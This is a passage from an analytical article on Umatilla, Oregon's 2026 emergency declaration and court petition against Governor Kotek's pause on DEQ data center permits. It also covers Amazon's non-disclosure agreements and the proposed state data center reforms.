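Section 401.309 lets a city council declare that an emergency exists "within the city." The city's emergency management agency also works within the city limits, unless it has an agreement to help elsewhere or another local government asks for its help. None of these provisions lets a council give orders to a state agency.

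The governor's powers are much broader. Declaring an emergency gives the governor "complete authority" over every state executive agency. The governor can also suspend an agency's rules or orders if following them strictly would hinder the emergency response. If the governor and a city both declare emergencies in the same place, the governor's emergency powers override the city's emergency ordinance or resolution.

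Umatilla's charter doesn't change this. In the City of Umatilla's *Charter* (2006), voters claimed as much power for the city as Oregon's constitution and laws allow, which is broad but still leaves the city subject to state law.

Kotek's office told OPB that the permit pause was within DEQ's "administrative authority." It has not defended the pause as an emergency measure. The courts would have to decide whether DEQ has that authority, and the council can't settle the question by declaring an emergency. OPB reported that when the city and county wanted to force DEQ to resume work in November, they had to ask a judge.

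### How a city asks the governor for help

A city that wants the governor to declare an emergency must send its request through the county that contains most of the city's property, and the county forwards it to the Oregon Department of Emergency Management. The request must include a preliminary assessment of damage, injuries and deaths, and a signed certification that "all local resources have been expended."

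Umatilla would have trouble meeting the last requirement, because the county would have to certify that local resources had run out. City staff had described the city's reserves as healthy, the existing data centers were still paying, and most of the claimed losses were payments the city had not started to receive.

A 2007 bill in the Oregon Legislature would originally have let certain cities send their requests straight to the state. An amendment instead required every county to set up a procedure for passing on city requests, and that requirement is still in the law.

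The process works best when the local government and the state want the same thing. During a drought, for example, Umatilla County staff proposed a resolution that combined a local declaration with a request for a state one. It was meant to give residents access to drought assistance and speed up any later request for state or federal aid.

In October 2026, by contrast, Umatilla would have been asking Kotek to declare an emergency because of her own directive. She could refuse, since the law permits a governor to declare an emergency but doesn't require it. If she agreed with the city, she could withdraw the letter without using emergency powers.

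### Can a policy decision be an emergency?

Read literally, the definition favors the city. Kotek's directive is a "human created" circumstance, and the city claims it threatens financial loss. The losses could affect the county and the school, fire and hospital districts as well as the city, which supports calling them widespread. The statute lists many examples of emergencies but introduces them with "including but not limited to," so an event doesn't have to be on the list.

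The law's examples of emergencies suggest that a delay in issuing permits does not qualify. They include fires, floods, drought, earthquakes, oil spills, disease, riots, terrorism and war. None is a government decision, whether lawful or allegedly unlawful. Courts often use a list of examples to decide how broadly to read a general phrase, and a permit delay has little in common with the events listed.

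The rest of the chapter also fits disasters better than state policy decisions. It makes local governments responsible for responding first and has the state step in when, for instance, the job is too large for them. That division of work makes little sense when the supposed emergency is the state's own decision, which the state could reverse.

A broad reading would also be hard to limit. A tax cut, a prison closure or a new wage law can threaten financial loss across a town. If each counted as an emergency, a council could declare one over almost any state policy it disliked. The city might answer that the loss must be widespread, but "widespread" excludes little without a dollar amount.

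The statute lists contamination, which made an earlier emergency in the Lower Umatilla Basin easier to justify. In June 2022 Doherty, then a Morrow County commissioner, pushed for a declaration over nitrate in the water. One critic told the Heppner Gazette-Times (2022) that Doherty should first have involved the committee already working on the basin's groundwater. Doherty replied that the declaration would have "no negative impact."

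The law's literal wording supports the city, but its examples and purpose favor a narrower reading. A court may never have to decide which reading is right. The resolution apparently imposes no curfew, evacuation or other duty on anyone, so few people would have a reason to challenge it. The dispute would become more serious if the city used the declaration to justify something it could not otherwise do.

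### Kotek's emergency over an economic shutdown

The best precedent for Umatilla's argument is Kotek's own emergency order. In January 2025 she declared a state of emergency in Morrow and Umatilla counties because of the "risk of economic shutdown." The order let the Port of Morrow spread wastewater on fields in winter, when its DEQ permit would normally have restricted it.

*Governor Kotek Declares State of Emergency Due to Risk of Economic Shutdown*, from the Oregon Governor's Office, describes the danger that year. Precipitation since November had been above the 95th percentile for the previous 23 years, and the port expected its wastewater storage to fill in February. It would then have had to stop accepting wastewater from food processors. The processors would have had to close, which could have sent thousands of workers home without pay.

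Kotek used her powers under chapter 401 to waive four conditions of the port's permit on certain farms. The order covered only fields ranked as low-risk in the permit or fields where groundwater flowed away from household wells. It lasted from 15 January to 28 February.

This helps Umatilla in two ways. Kotek accepted that a threat to jobs and businesses could be an emergency, even before any business had closed. A state environmental permit was also part of the problem, because it kept the port from disposing of more wastewater. Kotek said farmers and producers had warned her that "pausing operations even for a short time in February would be devastating." Umatilla's officials could make a similar complaint about her pause on data center permits.

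The 2025 emergency was still very different. Heavy rain and snow caused it, and the businesses at risk were already operating and could have closed within weeks. The permit pause threatens future data centers, which probably would not have paid Umatilla much for years.

The 2025 order also shows why the city's declaration can't restart the permits. Kotek could relax a DEQ permit because she had declared the emergency herself. A declaration by the city of Boardman, beside the port, would not have had the same effect.

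### Hood River and immigration enforcement

In the year before Umatilla's declaration, three other Oregon cities also declared emergencies over the actions of a higher level of government, in their case federal immigration enforcement.

Hillsboro's council declared an emergency first, on 18 November 2025. It accused US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) officers of detaining people without due process and questioning them because of their race or accent, according to Right Now Oregon's *Hillsboro declares state of emergency over ICE activity* (2025). Salem declared its own emergency on 1 December, as Moore (2025) reported in *Salem declares emergency over increased ICE activity, citing reports of unlawful arrests*.

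Hood River, downstream from Umatilla on the Columbia, declared an emergency on 12 December. The council ratified it a month later and, in a separate resolution, declared the city a sanctuary for people of any immigration status, according to Right Now Oregon's *Hood River council declares sanctuary city ratifies emergency order amid ICE concerns* (2026).

The city then acted within its own power, planning listening sessions for residents and training employees in how to respond when federal agents asked for records or access to city buildings. A supplemental budget in June 2026 included $37,900 for community meetings related to the emergency. These details come from Columbia Community Connection's *HR Council considers 11 townhouses on Wasco St., extension of emergency declaration* (2026).

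Hood River's declaration supported work that the city's own staff and local groups could do. It did not stop federal agents from making arrests there, but the city did not need it to. Umatilla's resolution, as far as reporters have described it, depends more on persuading Kotek or a judge to act.

Hood River's council also had to keep reconsidering whether the emergency still existed. It extended the declaration to 30 June and then considered extending it again to 31 July, citing recent reports of detentions. If Umatilla's council did the same, it would periodically have to explain what the pause had cost the city.

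The immigration declarations make Umatilla's look less unusual, but they don't prove that it is legally sound, because they show only how city councils have used the law and a court could interpret it differently. They also responded to arrests that had already happened and to residents' fear of leaving home. Those circumstances fit the statute's term "human suffering" better than a delay in future revenue fits the idea of a disaster.

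### An emergency clause is something else

City councils also declare emergencies just to make a law take effect sooner. In Oregon cities of 2,000 or more people, an ordinance normally takes effect 30 days after the council and mayor approve it. The council can avoid the wait if the measure is necessary for the city's immediate peace, health or safety. It must explain why in a separate section of the ordinance and get the votes of three-fourths of its members, according to Public.Law's *ORS 221.310*.

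Umatilla's council included an emergency clause in an August 2010 ordinance on flood maps so that the ordinance would take effect immediately (City of Umatilla, 2010). The clause gave the city no disaster powers.

The county commissioners did the same on 21 July 2021, when they adopted Umatilla County's *Emergency Operations Plan* (2021). Their ordinance declared that "an emergency does exist" so that the plan would take effect that day, although they were not responding to an actual emergency.

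In October 2026, Umatilla's council passed a resolution declaring that the city faced an actual emergency. This declaration was not an emergency clause. A resolution can take effect without the 30-day wait, as LegalFix's *Section 221.310* (2019) explains.

The two uses are easy to confuse in news about data centers because some cities have passed "emergency" moratoriums. An emergency clause is useful in a moratorium because it removes a 30-day wait during which developers could rush in applications. In June 2026, Seattle's council unanimously approved an emergency moratorium that temporarily freezes new large data centers (Seattle City Council, *City Council passes emergency data center moratorium and policy framework*, 2026). Umatilla, by contrast, declared an emergency to protest a policy that was delaying data centers.

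## The court petition and the dispute since the vote

On 11 November 2026, three weeks after the emergency vote, the city of Umatilla and Umatilla County asked a judge to make DEQ resume work on data center permits. Kotek had just won a second term and had given no sign of lifting the pause.

### Local governments on both sides

Officials across eastern and central Oregon had objected to the pause, but OPB named only the city and the county as petitioners. It did not name Hermiston, which had zoned about 800 acres for data centers.

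Other cities were imposing their own restrictions on data centers. Hood River, which had earlier declared an emergency over immigration enforcement, renewed its data center pause in November, according to Walker's *Data center pause renewed*. Hillsboro's moratorium was due to expire around 24 November unless the council extended it. North Plains was pursuing a permanent ban, but Megaw noted that the city would first have to change its land-use code, hold public hearings and give advance notice.

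Cities such as Hillsboro that don't want data centers can keep them out by council vote, using their own land-use rules, even while the state is issuing permits. Umatilla wants data centers, but the builders need permits from DEQ, so the city had to persuade Kotek or a judge.

### Kotek's re-election

Kotek defeated Drazan in the 3 November election, according to the Associated Press' *Democrat Tina Kotek wins reelection for governor in Oregon* (2026). She led 51.8 percent to 45.5 percent in early returns, VanderHart and Dake (2026) reported in *Oregon Gov. Tina Kotek projected to win re-election*.

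The election result is weak evidence that voters approved of the permit pause. Drazan had also endorsed a moratorium by mid-October, so voters had no clear choice on the question. The Associated Press described Kotek's campaign as mainly about homelessness, mental health and education.

The result meant that the governor who ordered the pause would still be in office when it was due to end and could extend it. The city and county filed their petition eight days after the election.

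### The argument against the pause

The city and county argue that Kotek exceeded her authority. According to OPB's description of the petition, they argue that she did not amend, suspend or repeal DEQ's rules for judging air and water permit applications, so the rules still apply and DEQ must consider each application on its merits. They call her order a "categorical suspension" because it stops data center applications regardless of how much each project would pollute.

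Kotek gave two reasons for the pause, her committee's report and the coming legislative session. Neither bears on whether a particular set of generators would meet the existing air standards, so this argument has some force.

The governor's earlier actions may also help the city. She declared a state of emergency before waiving parts of the Port of Morrow's wastewater permit in 2025, but did not declare one before the pause on data center permits. The city's lawyers could argue that DEQ could not set aside its usual process unless she declared an emergency or the rules were changed first.

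They could also cite Kotek's remark at the September rally, where, according to Willamette Week, she described the state-land pause as the closest she could come to a moratorium with the tools at her disposal. The remark is awkward for her, but it doesn't settle what her powers are, because a judge would look to the constitution and the statutes.

The city's argument is weakest where the city infers when DEQ must decide on an application from rules about how DEQ must judge it. A rule can require a decision on the merits without requiring one before July. The city has to show that a delay of almost nine months for a whole industry amounts to a refusal to apply the rules or is unreasonable in itself.

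### What the court can order

The city and county filed in circuit court, Oregon's general trial court. OPB did not report what kind of case they filed, but the order they want fits two kinds under Oregon law.

Mandamus is a court order requiring an official to carry out a legal duty. Under section 34.110 of the Oregon Revised Statutes, the law must specifically require the act, and the petitioner must have no other adequate remedy. The court can require an official to make a decision but generally can't choose the outcome when the law gives the official discretion.

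The other comes from section 183.490 of the state's Administrative Procedures Act, which lets a court compel an agency to act if it has unlawfully refused to make a decision or unreasonably delayed one. This would probably suit the city better, because it could win without finding a law that required DEQ to act by a particular date.

In either kind of case, a complete victory would only restart review of the applications. DEQ could still reject any that failed its air or water standards, and companies could still decide not to build.

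The pause was due to end 232 days after the petition. If the court took six months to rule and the state then appealed, the pause could expire before the city got any practical benefit. No hearing or ruling appeared in news coverage through 6 December.

### The claim of $1.2 billion

In the petition, the city and county warn that the pause could drive away more than $1.2 billion in "additional private investment". They say this investment is "actively being negotiated" but can't go ahead while the permits are frozen.

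In October the city had estimated its losses at $2.5 million a year in tax payments and $12 million in water infrastructure. Those estimates were of what the city would receive. The $1.2 billion is what companies would spend, mostly on buildings and equipment, and it covers the county as well as the city. The larger figure therefore doesn't mean that the expected harm had grown that much in three weeks.

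The $1.2 billion is modest for this industry. Buildings cost roughly $1 billion each, so it would pay for little more than one. Amazon's reported investment in eastern Oregon averaged more than $11 billion a year from 2023 to 2025, which is more than $1.2 billion every six weeks. It is plausible that companies were discussing projects of this size around Umatilla.

The effect on public revenue would be much smaller. If the $1.2 billion went into one campus on the terms of Amazon's 2022 agreement, the city and the county would each get about $1 million a year from the floor-space payment. Several smaller campuses would bring in more, because each would owe its own minimum payment.

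The petition's $1.2 billion figure is for "additional" investment, so the $5 billion in the headline of Udinmwen's article could be consistent with it if the larger figure includes projects already under way. The $1.2 billion at least appears in a court filing, where the state can challenge it.

That challenge would probably focus on the word "negotiated". A company in negotiations hasn't committed to anything, and it might have withdrawn for other reasons, such as the loss of a tax exemption under House Bill 4084. To show that the pause made companies withdraw, the city and county would need evidence from them, such as a letter making a project conditional on a permit by a certain date.

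### How the state could respond

DEQ declined to comment on the petition, and no court response from the state had become public by 6 December.

The most direct defense of the pause is that a governor can tell a state agency how to order its work. Oregon's constitution gives the governor the state's chief executive power, and Kotek's office has described the pause as within DEQ's "administrative authority." But the constitution also requires the governor to see that the laws are faithfully executed, and the city could reply that those laws include the permit rules, which Kotek left in place.

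Kotek also controls DEQ only indirectly. The governor appoints the members of the Environmental Quality Commission, which adopts the agency's rules and appoints its director. The city could argue that the legislature deliberately put a commission between the governor and individual permits. The state could answer that DEQ's director, Leah Feldon, accepted the instruction, so the court only has to decide whether DEQ itself may put off these applications.

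That may depend on how much choice the law leaves DEQ. New York's pause, as Davis Wright Tremaine described it, applies to "discretionary" environmental approvals, which the agency has some freedom to grant or refuse. A delay is easier to defend if Oregon law gives DEQ similar freedom over its permits, but the city has a better case if DEQ must issue a permit whenever an application meets the standards.

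The pause covers both federal and state pollution permits, according to The Corvallis Advocate's *In Effect, Gov. Kotek Just Put a Statewide Moratorium* (2026). A legal deadline for permit decisions would help the city, but the best-known federal one probably doesn't apply. The Clean Air Act gives regulators a year to decide on certain construction permits, but only for major sources of pollution, and no data center in Oregon counts as one. That deadline would also be longer than the pause. A shorter one in state law or DEQ's rules would help the city more.

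The state could also argue that the case is premature, since DEQ keeps working on draft permits until the public comment stage. Megaw reported that Stockdale had acknowledged this by the start of November. If none of the city's four projects has reached that stage, the state can argue that the pause hasn't yet stopped any permit in Umatilla. Amazon's site near Boardman had reached it, but Boardman is in Morrow County, which isn't one of the petitioners.

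The city will probably answer that the harm has already begun, because companies won't spend money on drafts that DEQ can't finish. The $1.2 billion therefore matters to the legal case as well as to the publicity. A suspended project would be much more concrete evidence of harm than an estimate.

Finally, the state could question whether the city and county are the right parties to bring the case. Companies apply for the air permits, and no company is reported to have joined the petition. The city's position is stronger on wastewater because it holds a DEQ permit for the cooling water that local data centers discharge. Kotek's letter expressly bars cities from modifying such permits to serve new data centers. If the city had an application waiting at DEQ, it could claim a direct injury rather than lost revenue from someone else's project.

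The state's best argument for now seems to be that the case is premature. A judge who agreed could dismiss the petition without deciding how far a governor's power over DEQ extends. But the argument would get weaker every month as more drafts became ready for comment.

### The secrecy agreements with Amazon

On 17 November, six days after the petition, Oregon Rural Action announced that the city and the county had signed non-disclosure agreements with Amazon. The group had found the agreements through public records requests. Seven other local governments in Umatilla and Morrow counties had signed them too.

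OPB reported, citing the group's press release, that the agreements renew automatically every three years and stay in effect for five years after either side ends one. A city that ended its agreement in November 2026 would have to keep Amazon's information confidential until November 2031.

The records included a 2017 email to Byron Smith, Hermiston's city manager, in which an Amazon representative declined to provide wastewater data unless the city signed an NDA. Becky Davison, a Hermiston resident, said in the press release that the data center boom was "built on a foundation of secrecy" and that Amazon was using NDAs to hide answers about water from the public. Amazon didn't respond to OPB before publication.

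Amazon announced on 2 October that it had stopped using NDAs with government agencies on data center projects. But it didn't say whether it had released agencies from existing ones, according to Novaknown's *Amazon Drops Government NDAs After Keeping County Data-Center Talks Secret* (2026). Unless Amazon releases them, the announcement may change little in Umatilla for years.

These contracts can be strict. One that Amazon signed with Pima County, Arizona, in 2023 barred the county from revealing, without Amazon's written consent, even that the two were talking, though Novaknown noted that it made an exception for public records law. Such an exception lets residents request documents, as Oregon Rural Action did, but they first have to know that there is something to ask for.

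The nondisclosure agreements (NDAs) with Amazon are poor evidence that Umatilla was suing on the company's behalf, although the timing of the announcement made it look that way. *NDAs are hiding data center deals, drawing ire from locals* (Hawkins, 2026) reports that companies use NDAs in data center deals across the country, so signing one is close to a routine condition of doing business with them. Nine local governments in the area had signed with Amazon, and only two went to court. The city also had an obvious motive of its own, since it depends on data center payments and had published its expected income from them in its budget.

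The agreements make the city's claims harder to check. Residents can't easily find out which companies are behind the $1.2 billion, how far the talks have gone, or what the city has offered. They also can't easily weigh the promised revenue against the water a new campus would use. Even if the city sincerely believes its estimates, it may still be asking the public to take them on trust.

Signing an NDA is also a choice, though many governments sign them. In Eugene, the city manager signed an order on 16 September that bars city employees from signing NDAs about data centers (Moore, 2026, *Eugene bans city employees from signing non-disclosure agreements for data centers*). But Eugene's budget doesn't depend on Amazon the way Umatilla's does, so the decision probably cost Eugene less.

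### What the governor's committee recommended

The Data Center Advisory Committee released its final report on 2 December. One of its seven members is Dan Dorran, who chairs the Umatilla County commission, according to the Oregon Department of Energy's *Oregon Data Center Advisory Committee* page. Dorran was therefore helping to write the committee's recommendations while the county was asking a court to end the pause, which gave Kotek the time she said she needed to consider them.

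The committee wants to keep some tax breaks but halve them for all future data centers and limit how long they last, according to McNamara (2026), in *State Advisers Urge Oregon to Cut Data Center Tax Breaks in Half*. It also wants to ban public bodies from signing NDAs that conceal a project's effects on public resources, and to require companies to name their ultimate parent in every permit application and report their water use monthly.

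Some of the proposals go beyond taxes and secrecy. Focal News' *Oregon Data Center Task Force Urges 50% Tax Break Cut* (2026) reported that new data centers would have to use clean energy, and existing ones would have four years to switch. Large data centers would help pay for grid upgrades and cut their power use when regional demand spikes. The committee also wants to keep data centers off high-value farmland, which could limit expansion in a farming region like the Lower Umatilla Basin.

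Several recommendations would change arrangements that Umatilla has already made with data center companies, or conditions its residents have complained about.

| Proposal | Situation around Umatilla in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Halve property tax breaks for future data centers | Amazon's 2022 agreement exempts buildings and servers in full, in exchange for set payments |
| End tax breaks for replacement computers | The 2022 agreement exempts replacement servers too |
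| Charge a school fee of 30 percent of the tax otherwise due | Amazon's school fee is about $60,000 a year per campus |
| Ban NDAs that conceal effects on public resources | The city and county have both signed NDAs with Amazon |
| Phase out diesel backup generators | Amazon's 14 sites in the basin rely on them |
| Review projects within 1,500 feet of homes and schools | Josh Walton, who lived 450 feet from an Amazon campus, received no notice of it |

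The school fee could be the most expensive change. A building worth $1 billion might owe $15 million a year in tax without an exemption, so the fee would be $4.5 million. That is about 75 times the school fee in Amazon's agreement, and more than the roughly $2.6 million the company would pay all recipients combined for one such building.

If the company still builds, the city itself might come out about even. With half the building's value taxable, the city would collect roughly $1 million to $1.5 million a year at its own tax rate, compared with about $1 million from its share of the floor-space payment. The other local districts would gain far more.

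The proposal on replacement computers could matter more over time than the 50 percent cut. Operators replace servers every few years, so most of the equipment in a building could be fully taxable well before a 15-year exemption ended. That would raise revenue but also expose local budgets to the swings in value that occurred in Umatilla when one owner began removing old servers from the tax roll.

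None of this is law, and the proposed cut in tax breaks would apply to future development. The legislature would decide whether projects already under contract, including two of Umatilla's four, count as future development.

### Plans for the 2027 session

Oregon's legislature convenes in January 2027. More than a dozen legislators have drafted or backed competing plans for data centers, and Kotek has promised her own bill, according to Focal News' *Oregon Lawmakers Race to Regulate Data Centers* (2026). She had not released its details by 29 November. The legislators' proposals range from higher taxes to a three-year moratorium, according to Focal News' *Oregon Lawmakers Drown Data Center Debate* (2026).

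Kotek wants the reforms passed within 60 days of the start of the session. Margaret Hoffmann, the committee's co-chair, told Focal News that the state needed to send "a clear market signal" about what data centers must do to build in Oregon. If legislators met Kotek's goal, the new rules would be in place by about the end of March, three months before the permit pause is due to end. Kotek would then have little reason to continue the pause, unless DEQ needed the time to put the rules into effect.

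With so many competing bills, that schedule looks optimistic. If legislators didn't agree by the summer, Kotek would have to either let DEQ issue permits under the old rules or extend a pause she had justified as temporary. An extension would strengthen the city's claim that the delay was unreasonable.

A three-year moratorium would be much worse for Umatilla than Kotek's letter, and the petition would do little to stop it. The city and county argue that the governor lacked the authority to suspend the permits and that she left the existing rules in force, but the legislature can change the law those rules depend on.
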